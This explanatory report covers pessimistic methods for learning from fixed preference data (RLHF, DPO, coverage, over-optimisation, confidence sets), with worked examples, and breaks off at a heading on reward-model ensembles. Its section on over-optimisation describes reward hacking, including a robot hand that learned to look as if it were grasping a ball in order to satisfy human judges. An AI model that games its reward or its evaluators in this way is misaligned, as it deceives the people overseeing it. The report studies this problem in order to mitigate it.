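# Pessimism and adversarial critics in learning from fixed preference data

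## What does it mean to learn from fixed preference data?

Learning from fixed preference data means training a language model on a finished collection of comparisons. Each comparison contains a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response a judge preferred, where the judge is a person or another AI model. Nobody adds comparisons once training starts, so the model can learn about good and bad responses only from the existing ones.

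Developers use the method on a model that can already write fluent text, usually after a round of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Comparisons are attractive because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an expert answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

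### One prompt, two responses, one label

Preference data consist of n triples (x, y⁺, y⁻), where x is a prompt, y⁺ is the response a labeller preferred and y⁻ is the one the labeller rejected. For example, if x is "Why is the sky blue?", y⁺ might be "Air scatters blue light more than red" and y⁻ might be "The sky reflects the sea."

The *policy* is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses, where π(y | x) is the probability that it writes y when given x. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the model that training starts from. In theoretical work, such as *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), it also wrote both responses in every pair. This doesn't always hold in practice. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from the supervised models, but some came from later versions. In *Direct Preference Optimization*,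 Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) wanted to reuse public datasets, where the model that wrote the responses may be unavailable. When it is, they train a model to imitate the preferred responses and use that as the reference policy.

The theory assumes that the labels depend on an unobserved *true reward*, r*(x, y), which measures how good the judges consider response y to prompt x. The aim is a policy with a high expected true reward, which is the average of r*(x, y) over incoming prompts and the policy's responses.

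A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, making a long chain of decisions. Unlike in chess, no opponent moves between these decisions, so each new situation is just the text so far. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use this fact to treat a whole response as a single action. The problem then becomes a contextual bandit, in which the model receives a prompt, gives one response, and gets one reward, which ends the episode. The set of possible actions is still very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and any dataset contains only a tiny fraction of them.

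### From labels to rewards

To get from labels to rewards one needs an assumption about how judges choose. Nearly all the work in this area uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is a close relative of the rating system in chess:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The gap between two responses' rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds that the higher-reward response is preferred. If the rewards are equal, each response is preferred half the time. A gap of 1.10 gives the better response a 75% chance, because e^1.10 is about 3 and odds of three to one are 75%. A gap of 2.20 gives it a 90% chance.

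The model allows for judges who disagree. The InstructGPT labellers, for example, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair had the same reward gap and the labellers judged independently, the better response would win about 84% of comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 1.6. Real pairs vary, so this only gives a sense of the scale. The model does not allow a cycle, in which judges tend to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because no assignment of rewards can produce one.

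The formula depends only on differences in reward, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of reward. If two responses to a prompt have rewards 2.10 and 1.00, the first wins 75% of the time, and adding 100 to both rewards does not change this. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions give identical preference probabilities if their difference depends only on the prompt. They also prove that such functions lead to the same best policy under the training objective below, so the ambiguity does no harm. But a reward of 3 means nothing by itself, and it cannot be compared with a reward of 3 on another prompt. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by convention, shifting their scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

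### Fit a reward, then maximise it

The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. The first fits a *reward model*, a function r that scores a response to a prompt. In practice r is a language model whose last layer puts out a single number instead of a next token. Training looks for the r under which the recorded labels were most probable, which is the same as minimising the *data-fit loss*:

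L(r) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)).

A label to which the reward model gave a probability of 75% adds 0.29 to the sum. The opposite label would have added 1.39. If four labellers compare the same two responses and three prefer the first, the loss is lowest when the first response's reward is 1.10 higher than the second's. At that gap, the model gives the first response a 75% chance of being preferred. If there is only one label, or all the labels agree, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches a minimum. Theorists usually rule this out by assuming that rewards lie within fixed bounds.

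The second step trains the policy to earn a high score from the fitted reward model, which carries a hat, r̂, to mark it as an estimate:

maximise over π: E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E averages over prompts and over responses that π writes. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and for a given prompt it is

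KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

The divergence is the average, over the policy's responses, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under the policy than under the reference policy. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and infinite if the policy ever writes a response that the reference policy never would. If the reference policy splits evenly between two responses and the policy splits 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.37. The number β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

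The penalty is included because the reward model is reliable only near the responses used to fit it. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit over-optimisation, in which true quality falls as the policy learns to exploit rewards that the model overestimates. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer. For the second step, developers have mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples responses from the policy, scores them and adjusts the policy slightly towards those that scored well.

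### Direct preference optimisation

PPO needs a separate reward model and a constant supply of new responses. Rafailov and colleagues used simple algebra to derive a method that needs neither, called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Much of the later work on pessimism reuses DPO's central idea.

Fix a prompt x and any reward function r, and define a new policy by reweighting the reference policy:

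π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take logarithms, solve for r, and put the result into the objective of the second step. For this prompt the objective becomes

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches 0 only when π equals π_r. So π_r is the best policy, with no search required. In the example with two responses, an even reference policy and a reward gap of 1.10, π_r writes the better response 75% of the time at β = 1 and 90% of the time at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, the odds are about 60,000 to 1 in favor of the better response.

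Nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum runs over every possible response. But the formula also works in reverse. Solved for the reward, it reads

r(x, y) = β · log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x),

and the awkward last term depends on the prompt alone. Such terms drop out of every Bradley-Terry comparison. Substituting this expression into the data-fit loss therefore leaves a loss that contains only the policy and the reference policy:

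L_DPO(π) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log σ( β · log(π(yᵢ⁺ | xᵢ) / π_ref(yᵢ⁺ | xᵢ)) − β · log(π(yᵢ⁻ | xᵢ) / π_ref(yᵢ⁻ | xᵢ)) ).

In DPO, the policy also serves as the reward model. A response's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, weighted by the probability, under the current scores, that the rejected response is better. This weight is 0.5 at the start, when the two policies are identical, and falls to 0.25 once the preferred response scores 1.10 higher than the rejected one. In the DPO experiments, the language model could degenerate without this weight. DPO did as well as PPO or better on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

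*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the KL penalty enters the DPO loss only implicitly, through the reference policy in the denominators. DPO and PPO share the same ideal solution in theory, but a real dataset may not determine that solution, and Song and colleagues prove that a policy trained with DPO can end up infinitely far from its reference policy in KL divergence. PPO measures the divergence on responses generated by the current policy, while DPO uses only the responses in the dataset.

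### Offline and online

This literature uses "offline" and "online" in two senses. *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) calls training offline when the preference data are fixed in advance and online when the model can obtain newly annotated preferences during training. The offline case matters mainly because fresh annotation at every round is expensive. Song and colleagues instead call a method online if it samples responses from the current policy, even when the reward model that scores them was trained on the existing fixed labels. PPO with a fixed reward model is therefore offline in the first sense and online in the second. This report uses the first sense, so "offline" means that no new preference judgements are collected during training.

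Sampling responses from the current policy can improve results even without new human preference data. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained policies with the same loss and changed only whether the responses came from a fixed dataset or the current policy. A preference model fitted to the same fixed pairs labelled the policy's responses. At equal KL divergence from the starting model, sampling from the policy generally gave better results on all four datasets, and its best results were also higher. The experiments did not include state-of-the-art models, and the lead was small on two of the datasets.

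### Coverage

*Coverage* is how well the data represent the responses that a policy would produce. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example with no prompt and only three possible responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The dataset contains one comparison, in which a beat b.

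Response c does not appear in the data, so a reward model can give it any score without changing the data-fit loss. DPO has the same gap because its loss is lowest whenever the policy gives b zero probability, regardless of how it splits the rest between a and c. A policy that half the time produces c, the worst of the three responses, fits the data as well as one that always produces a.

Huang and colleagues measure a policy's coverage by averaging the ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over the responses that the policy writes. The reference policy scores 1, the lowest possible value. Always writing a scores 1/0.45, or about 2.2, and always writing c scores 10. If the reference policy wrote c once in a million times, that last score would be a million, and a dataset of 33,000 pairs would have about a 6% chance of containing c. *Single-policy coverage* (single-policy concentrability, in the papers)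 requires a low score for one good policy, here the one that always writes a. A stricter condition requires a low score for every policy that training might produce, including the one that always writes c.

When coverage is counted string by string like this, almost any long response is badly covered. Real reward models do better than this count suggests because neural networks tend to give similar scores to similar text, but it is hard to know in advance how much better. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs the strict coverage condition, whereas coverage of policies near the reference policy is enough for the two-step procedure. They offer this as one reason why PPO can beat DPO, but Tang and colleagues tested coverage as an explanation for the performance gap in their own experiments and did not find it convincing.

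Three more terms come from reinforcement learning. The *actor* is what chooses the actions, here the policy. A *critic* is a reward model trained to score the current policy as low as the data allow. (PPO also has a critic, but that one is a network that predicts the reward still to come.) *Pessimism* means choosing a policy by a low estimate of its reward that is still consistent with the data. Ji and colleagues combine all three in a Stackelberg game, in which the policy is chosen first and the critic is then trained against it. With the responses a, b and c, the single label is equally consistent with c's reward being ten points above a's or ten points below it. Pessimism uses the lower reward for c, so the policy writes a.

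## Why does training over-estimate the reward of unseen responses?

A reward model can score an unfamiliar response too high or too low, and these errors may average to zero over all unseen responses. But training moves the policy towards responses with high estimated rewards, which are more likely to have positive errors. The labels may also place no limit on an unseen response's reward, in which case the estimate depends on arbitrary details of the network and the optimiser.

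### Picking the highest of many noisy estimates

Suppose a prompt has one well-covered response with a true reward of 1, which can be estimated from the data to within 0.1. It also has ten unseen responses with a true reward of 0, whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each of these ten estimates is right on average, but the highest of them averages 1.54 and exceeds the estimate for the well-covered response about 82% of the time. A policy that always writes the response with the highest estimate therefore gets an average true reward of about 0.18, when it could have gotten 1. With a hundred unseen responses, the highest estimate averages 2.51, and the policy almost never writes the good response.

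Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overvalued the item most. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates, because the expected maximum of n such errors is at most √(2 ln n) standard errors. For the 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, that limit is about 47 standard errors. The real figure must be far lower, because the errors for similar texts are not independent.

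The policy in the example does badly because the uncertainty is unequal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a case in which the estimate equals the true reward plus independent noise, with the same spread of noise for every response. If the true reward and the noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of estimated reward adds half a point of true reward on average. The policy's true reward is then lower than estimated, but optimising harder never reduces it. In their experiments, however, true quality eventually fell, which they attribute mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps.

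The example uses naive estimates. Someone who knew in advance that unseen responses have true rewards near 0 would discount an estimate of 1.54. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that this works in its model. If the estimate is the average reward given the data and a correct prior distribution, then the policy's expected estimated reward equals its expected true reward, even though the policy picks high estimates. But nobody has a correct prior for the rewards of all possible texts, and the standard data-fit loss doesn't include one.

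### Rewards that the labels leave open

In the example above, every estimate was at least centred on the truth. In the three-response example of Liu and colleagues, where a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the only label prefers a to b and leaves c's reward completely open. The reference policy gives a and b the same probability, so the reference terms cancel and the DPO loss becomes

log(1 + (π(b) / π(a))^β).

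The probability of c does not appear in it. With β = 1, three possible policies compare as follows:

| Policy | π(a) | π(b) | π(c) | DPO loss | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.675 |
| Mostly a | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| Mostly c | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.095 |

Moving from the reference policy to the "mostly c" policy cuts the loss by more than 80%, but it also cuts the true reward by about the same percentage. The "mostly c" policy's implied reward is 3.8 points higher for c than for a, although nobody compared the two.

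The last two policies have the same loss, so which one training reaches depends on how it changes the network. If each response had its own adjustable score, gradient descent would raise a's score, lower b's and leave c's unchanged, so c's probability would shrink as a's grew. But in a real network all responses share the same parameters. A step that makes b less likely can also make a less likely, and the lost probability has to go to other responses.

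In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) reproduced this in a toy problem. A small recurrent network chose one of three actions at each step, and the data contained one comparison between two complete sequences. They first trained the network to imitate the preferred sequence, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC. IPO and SLiC use the same difference in implied rewards as DPO but apply different losses to it. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data and made the two compared sequences less likely.

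This gap is very large for a language model. Each comparison constrains only the difference between two rewards, so 33,000 comparisons constrain at most 33,000 differences. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under conditions that conflicting labels can satisfy, infinitely many policies minimise the loss while giving some probability to unseen responses.

These problems affect PPO and DPO differently. PPO reinforces whichever of its sampled responses score highest, so it selects for over-estimated rewards. DPO drifts towards unseen responses because its loss doesn't hold their probability down.

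### Why preferred responses can become less likely

In the "mostly c" policy, the probability of a is a fifth of its value in the reference policy, even though a won its only comparison. The DPO loss still improves because it depends only on the ratio of a's probability to b's, and b's probability has fallen by a factor of 45. Liu and colleagues found that the probability of preferred responses can also fall substantially when DPO trains a real language model.

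This fall can happen even when the policy improves. Developers usually train the reference policy to imitate the preferred responses before they run DPO, so those responses resemble samples from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over such samples is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative unless the two policies are the same. So almost any change to the policy makes the preferred responses less likely on average. In their summarisation experiments, quality rose as this average fell, up to a point, and then declined.

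Where the probability goes matters, but the loss is the same whether it goes to responses better than the preferred ones in the data or to responses like c.

### One unlucky label can be enough

The two-step procedure can fail even when the dataset is huge. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves this with only four responses. Its greedy policy always picks the response with the highest fitted reward. The fitted reward minimises the data-fit loss within fixed bounds.

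Two features of a response determine its reward. The first feature lowers the true reward by 1, and the second raises it by 0.1. Response 1 has both features, response 2 has only the first, response 3 has neither, and response 4 has only the second. Response 4 is therefore the best. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, and the other is between responses 2 and 3.

The many comparisons of responses 1 and 2 measure the second feature accurately. They reveal nothing about the first feature, because both responses have it. All the evidence on the first feature comes from the single comparison of responses 2 and 3. Response 3 is better by one point, but under the Bradley-Terry model the judge still prefers response 2 about 27% of the time. When that happens, the fitted effect of the first feature rises as far as the bounds allow. For large n, the bounds in the paper give roughly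 these values:

| Response | True reward | Fitted reward after the unlucky label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The greedy policy produces response 1, whose true reward is one point lower than response 4's. More comparisons of responses 1 and 2 don't help. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the expected loss stays at or above 0.1. They state this result for every n above 1, although one step of their proof assumes n above 500.

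Response 1 appears in nearly every comparison and still has the most inflated reward. Counting how often a response appears in the data can therefore be misleading, because the accuracy of its reward depends on which differences the comparisons measure. The data are also sufficient to choose well, since they show that the second feature is good and response 4 has only that feature. A pessimistic method's loss on the same problem shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the greedy policy fails because of how it uses the data.

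### Measuring the fall in true quality

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges would take a huge number of new labels. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, and treated its score as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

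They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d defined as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

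PPO: d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting score at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies and more data both raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same too.

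Rafailov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in methods without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven strengths of the KL penalty. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summary beat the one in the dataset. This win rate also rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy. With weak penalties, it often peaked after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation when trained with IPO.

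Response length contributed some of the over-optimisation, and smaller models' implied rewards followed length more closely. But correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. GPT-4's verdicts are only a proxy for human judgement, so these curves are weaker evidence than a comparison with a known true reward.

### Results on newer models

Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. Their proxies were Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They used best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached.

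Their theory treats the task as picking the largest of many normally distributed true rewards. M comparisons include at most 2M responses, and the labels carry no information about any others. The most that a policy can gain over the reference policy is therefore limited by the best of those 2M responses. The theory also limits the gain through the KL divergence K, which gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

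where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), moving further from the reference policy cannot raise this limit and risks over-optimisation.

The measured peaks grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4, so collecting more labels is an inefficient way to make heavy optimisation safe. A curve based on log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well (99.0%), but √(log M) did better in statistical tests for the two larger ones. The experiment selected or reweighted responses from a fixed 4-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't show that a policy trained with PPO would follow the same curve.

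*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), studies how over-estimation enters the training of Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. Their training method samples several responses to a prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. An over-estimate is therefore most harmful when it lifts a bad response above the average. The researchers calculate how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to move each response to the other side of the average, and give less weight to responses with fragile scores, which a small change would move across. In most of their tests, this gave the highest win rate according to a gold model. The result is consistent with the idea that fragile scores cause much of the damage, but the evidence is indirect because the reweighting also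 makes the policy updates more conservative.

### How this differs from overfitting and wrong labels

A model overfits when it does better on its training examples than on new examples from the same source. Developers can usually detect this with held-out data. Over-optimisation is harder to detect because training changes which responses the policy produces. Responses that the reference policy almost never produces are unlikely to appear in a held-out set, but the trained policy may produce them often. Huang and colleagues call the problem counterfactual because the dataset cannot show how judges would have rated responses it doesn't contain.

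The experiments support this distinction. Gao and colleagues found that training a proxy four times on the same comparisons did not change the gold score, but training it on four times as many comparisons improved the score substantially. Rafailov and colleagues found that quality often fell during the first pass through the data, before the model had seen any comparison twice. In their experiments, the accuracy of the implied rewards on preference pairs also did not predict the win rate for models of the same size. Held-out tests still have some use, because Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well.

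Over-optimisation can occur even when every label is correct. Gao and colleagues' gold model always labelled the response with the higher true reward as the better one, and true quality still fell. Random labelling mistakes matter less as the number of comparisons grows. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of their labels, the peak reward still grew at roughly the same slow rate.

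Human judges can also make systematic mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball, because that satisfied the judges. More comparisons from the same judges would only have confirmed the mistake. Pessimism wouldn't have corrected it either, because it lowers only rewards that the labels leave uncertain.

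## How does a low reward estimate help, and what does it guarantee?

Pessimism replaces each estimated reward with a lower one, and it subtracts most where the data are least informative. A poorly covered response can then win only if its estimate beats the others by more than its extra uncertainty. In the simplest version, *pointwise pessimism*, every response gets its own lower bound. There are four steps:

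1. Fit a reward model r̂ to the labels in the usual way.
2. Estimate the uncertainty u(x, y) of each response's reward, for example its standard error.
3. Subtract a multiple of the uncertainty: r_low(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − k · u(x, y).
4. Choose the response with the highest r_low, or train the policy to write such responses.

The earlier prompt has one well-covered response (true reward 1, standard error 0.1) and ten unseen ones (true reward 0, standard error 1). Subtracting two standard errors from each estimate (k = 2) lowers the highest of the ten unseen estimates from an average of 1.54 to −0.46, but lowers the well-covered response's average estimate only from 1 to 0.8. The policy then picks an unseen response less than 3% of the time, down from 82%, and its average true reward rises from 0.18 to about 0.97.

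Pessimism is meant to find the best response that the data support, which may not be the best response overall. If one of the unseen responses had a true reward of 2, its lower bound would average 0, and the policy would usually still pick the covered response.

The right k also depends on the number of candidates. With a hundred unseen responses, a margin of two standard errors lets one of them win about 23% of the time, and a margin of three reduces this to about 1%. If all possible 100-token responses were unrelated, the margin would have to reach the 47 standard errors calculated earlier, which would be much larger than any real difference in reward. A useful lower bound therefore has to use what the comparisons show about similar responses.

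### A penalty for linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues do this by assuming that the reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers (features) that describe the response and θ is a list of weights. In a language model, φ would be the output of the network without its last layer. Each comparison provides information about the weights only along the difference between the two responses' features, z = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻). The matrix Σ, the average of z zᵀ over the n comparisons, shows how much information the data provide about the weights in each direction.

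Let θ̂ be the weights that minimise the data-fit loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around θ̂:

√((θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂)) ≤ f, where f is proportional to √((d + log(1/δ)) / n).

The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that many comparisons measure and long in the others. *Pessimistic maximum likelihood* scores a response by the lowest reward that any weights in the ellipsoid give it. If Σ has an inverse, this has a simple formula:

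r_low = θ̂ · (φ − v) − f · √((φ − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − v)).

The last square root, the coverage factor, is large for a response whose features point in a direction that the comparisons barely cover. Zhu and colleagues apply the formula to a policy's average features, so they bound the policy's expected reward (on-average pessimism). This is the same as a pointwise bound when there is only one prompt and the policy always writes the same response.

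The vector v is needed because comparisons measure only differences between responses. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the first feature, which both have, so without v the penalty could be arbitrarily large for both. Setting v to the second response's features cancels the shared feature and keeps the penalty moderate. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

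In the four-response problem from the previous section, one unlucky label made response 1 look best. The penalty corrects this because only one of the n comparisons measured the first feature, while all the others measured the second. With v = 0, response 4, which has only the second feature, gets a coverage factor of about 1. Response 1, which has both features, gets about √n, so with 10,000 comparisons its penalty is about a hundred times larger than response 4's.

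Since f shrinks as 1/√n, the penalty on response 4 shrinks as data accumulate, while the penalty on response 1 doesn't. If the ellipsoid contains the true weights, response 1's lower bound cannot exceed its true reward of −0.9. Response 3 has neither feature and scores exactly 0, so it beats response 1. The policy picks response 3 until response 4's lower bound rises above 0, then switches to response 4, which is the best of the four.

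In general, the loss compared with the best policy is at most 2f times that policy's coverage factor. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same coverage. A similar guarantee holds when developers split rankings of several responses into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

### The worst reward that fits the labels

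Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption of linearity. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, works with any class of reward functions. It keeps every function that fits the labels almost as well as the best one:

R = { r : n · L(r) ≤ n · L(r̂) + ζ },

where L is the data-fit loss and ζ is a slack. This is a *confidence set*. If the slack is large enough for the size of the class, R contains the true reward with high probability. FREEHAND then returns the policy with the best worst case:

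maximise over π: min over r in R of ( E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ).

E_π[r] is the policy's expected reward under r, and E_ref[r] is the expected reward of a fixed comparison policy, here the reference policy. Subtracting E_ref[r] serves the same purpose as v in the linear formula.

In the three-response example of Liu and colleagues, the only label prefers a to b. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the slack is 0.2. In the best fit, the reward of a exceeds that of b by 1, and the loss is 0.31. The confidence set allows a loss of up to 0.51, so it contains every reward function in which the reward of a exceeds that of b by at least 0.4, with the reward of c anywhere between 0 and 1.

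| Policy | Worst-case advantage over the reference policy | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.675 |
| Always c | −0.72 | 0 |
| Always a | 0.12 | 1 |
| a 90%, c 10% | 0.18 | 0.9 |

FREEHAND chooses the policy in the last row. It moves all of b's probability to a, because the label supports that, and leaves c at the 10% it had in the reference policy. Writing c more or less often would be risky, because c might be bad or good. Here this caution makes the policy 0.1 worse than always writing a.

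If the true reward is in the confidence set, FREEHAND chooses a policy at least as good as the reference policy, however small the dataset. This is because the reference policy's advantage over itself is 0 under every reward function, so the chosen policy's worst-case advantage over it is at least 0.

### Why it is enough to cover one good policy

To say how much better than the reference policy the result will be, one needs a measure of coverage that suits comparisons. Take any two responses y and y′ to a prompt and let e be the error of a reward function r on the gap between them:

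e = [r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′)] − [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)].

Zhan and colleagues define the coverage coefficient of a policy π as

C(π) = max over r of E[e] / √(E_data[e²]),

or 0 if this is negative. In the numerator, π writes y and the reference policy writes y′. In the denominator, both responses come from the data. A coefficient of 3 means that a reward function with a typical error of 0.1 on the data can under-estimate π's advantage by up to 0.3.

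If the reference policy generated the data, C(π) is at most the square root of the largest ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). This bound is about 1.5 for the policy that always outputs a and 3.2 for the one that always outputs c. The coefficient can be much smaller when the reward functions share structure, as linear ones do.

With this measure, single-policy coverage means that C(π) is small for one good policy. The stricter condition, *all-policy coverage*, means that C(π) is small for every policy that training might return.

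A short proof shows why pessimism needs only single-policy coverage. Write A(π, r) for the advantage of π over the reference policy under r, and low(π) for its smallest value in the confidence set. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest low(π), and let π° be any good policy that the data cover. Then

A(π°, r*) − A(π̂, r*) ≤ A(π°, r*) − low(π̂) ≤ A(π°, r*) − low(π°).

The first inequality holds because the confidence set contains r*, so low(π̂) cannot exceed π̂'s true advantage. The second holds because π̂ has the highest worst case. The right-hand side depends only on π° and measures how far the worst case underestimates π°'s true advantage. Every reward function in the confidence set is close to r* on the data, and a small C(π°) means these functions are also close to r* on π°.

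Without pessimism, the policy π̂ maximises the fitted reward r̂. The same argument then leaves an extra term, A(π̂, r̂) − A(π̂, r*), which is the over-estimate for the policy that training picks. Nobody knows in advance which policy that will be, so the data would have to cover every policy that training might pick.

Filling in the sizes gives the theorem of Zhan and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ,

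loss compared with π° ≤ c · C(π°) · κ · √(log(N/δ) / n).

N is the number of meaningfully different reward functions in the class (for linear rewards, log N is roughly d), and c is an unspecified constant. Halving the bound takes about four times as many comparisons.

The factor κ is one over the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve σ within the allowed range of rewards. Where the curve is flat, a large change in the reward gap hardly changes the labels, so the exact gap is hard to estimate from them. If rewards span one point, κ is about 5. If they span five points, κ is about 150, and the bound requires nearly 900 times as many comparisons. Because of this and the unknown constant, a developer can use the theorem to see how the loss scales, but not to calculate how many comparisons to collect.

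The data must also cover whole responses. Zhan and colleagues prove that it isn't enough for the data to contain each token of a good response in the right position. In a version of their counterexample, responses have two words, and the data contain only "yes no" and "no yes". One possible reward function gives a point for each "yes", and another gives a point for each "no". Both give one point to every response in the data, so no number of labels can distinguish them. But the best response is "yes yes" under the first and "no no" under the second. Even with pessimism, any policy must lose at least one of the two available points under one of these functions.

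All of these guarantees assume that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the class of reward functions contains the true reward.

### Why nobody can compute the confidence set for a neural network

For linear rewards, the worst reward can be found with one formula that uses the inverse of a d × d matrix. Neural networks have no such formula. Their features change during training, and there is no simple way to describe the set of all settings of their billions of parameters that fit the labels almost equally well. Finding the worst setting for a single policy is already a hard optimisation problem, and finding the best policy requires solving it again for each candidate. Zhan and colleagues call this step computationally hard in general, and Zhu and colleagues warn that it may not be possible to implement their method directly with neural networks.

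Non-linear rewards also create a statistical problem. When Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to these rewards, the bound gains a term that depends on the reward function's curvature and does not vanish as the number of comparisons grows. They leave open how to remove this term.

One option is to replace the limit on the data-fit loss with a penalty, then alternate between training the policy and the worst-case reward. Zhan and colleagues derive the updates for this method, and the worst-case reward is the critic discussed in the next section. The other option is to keep pointwise pessimism but replace the uncertainty u with something easy to compute.

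### Ensembles of reward models

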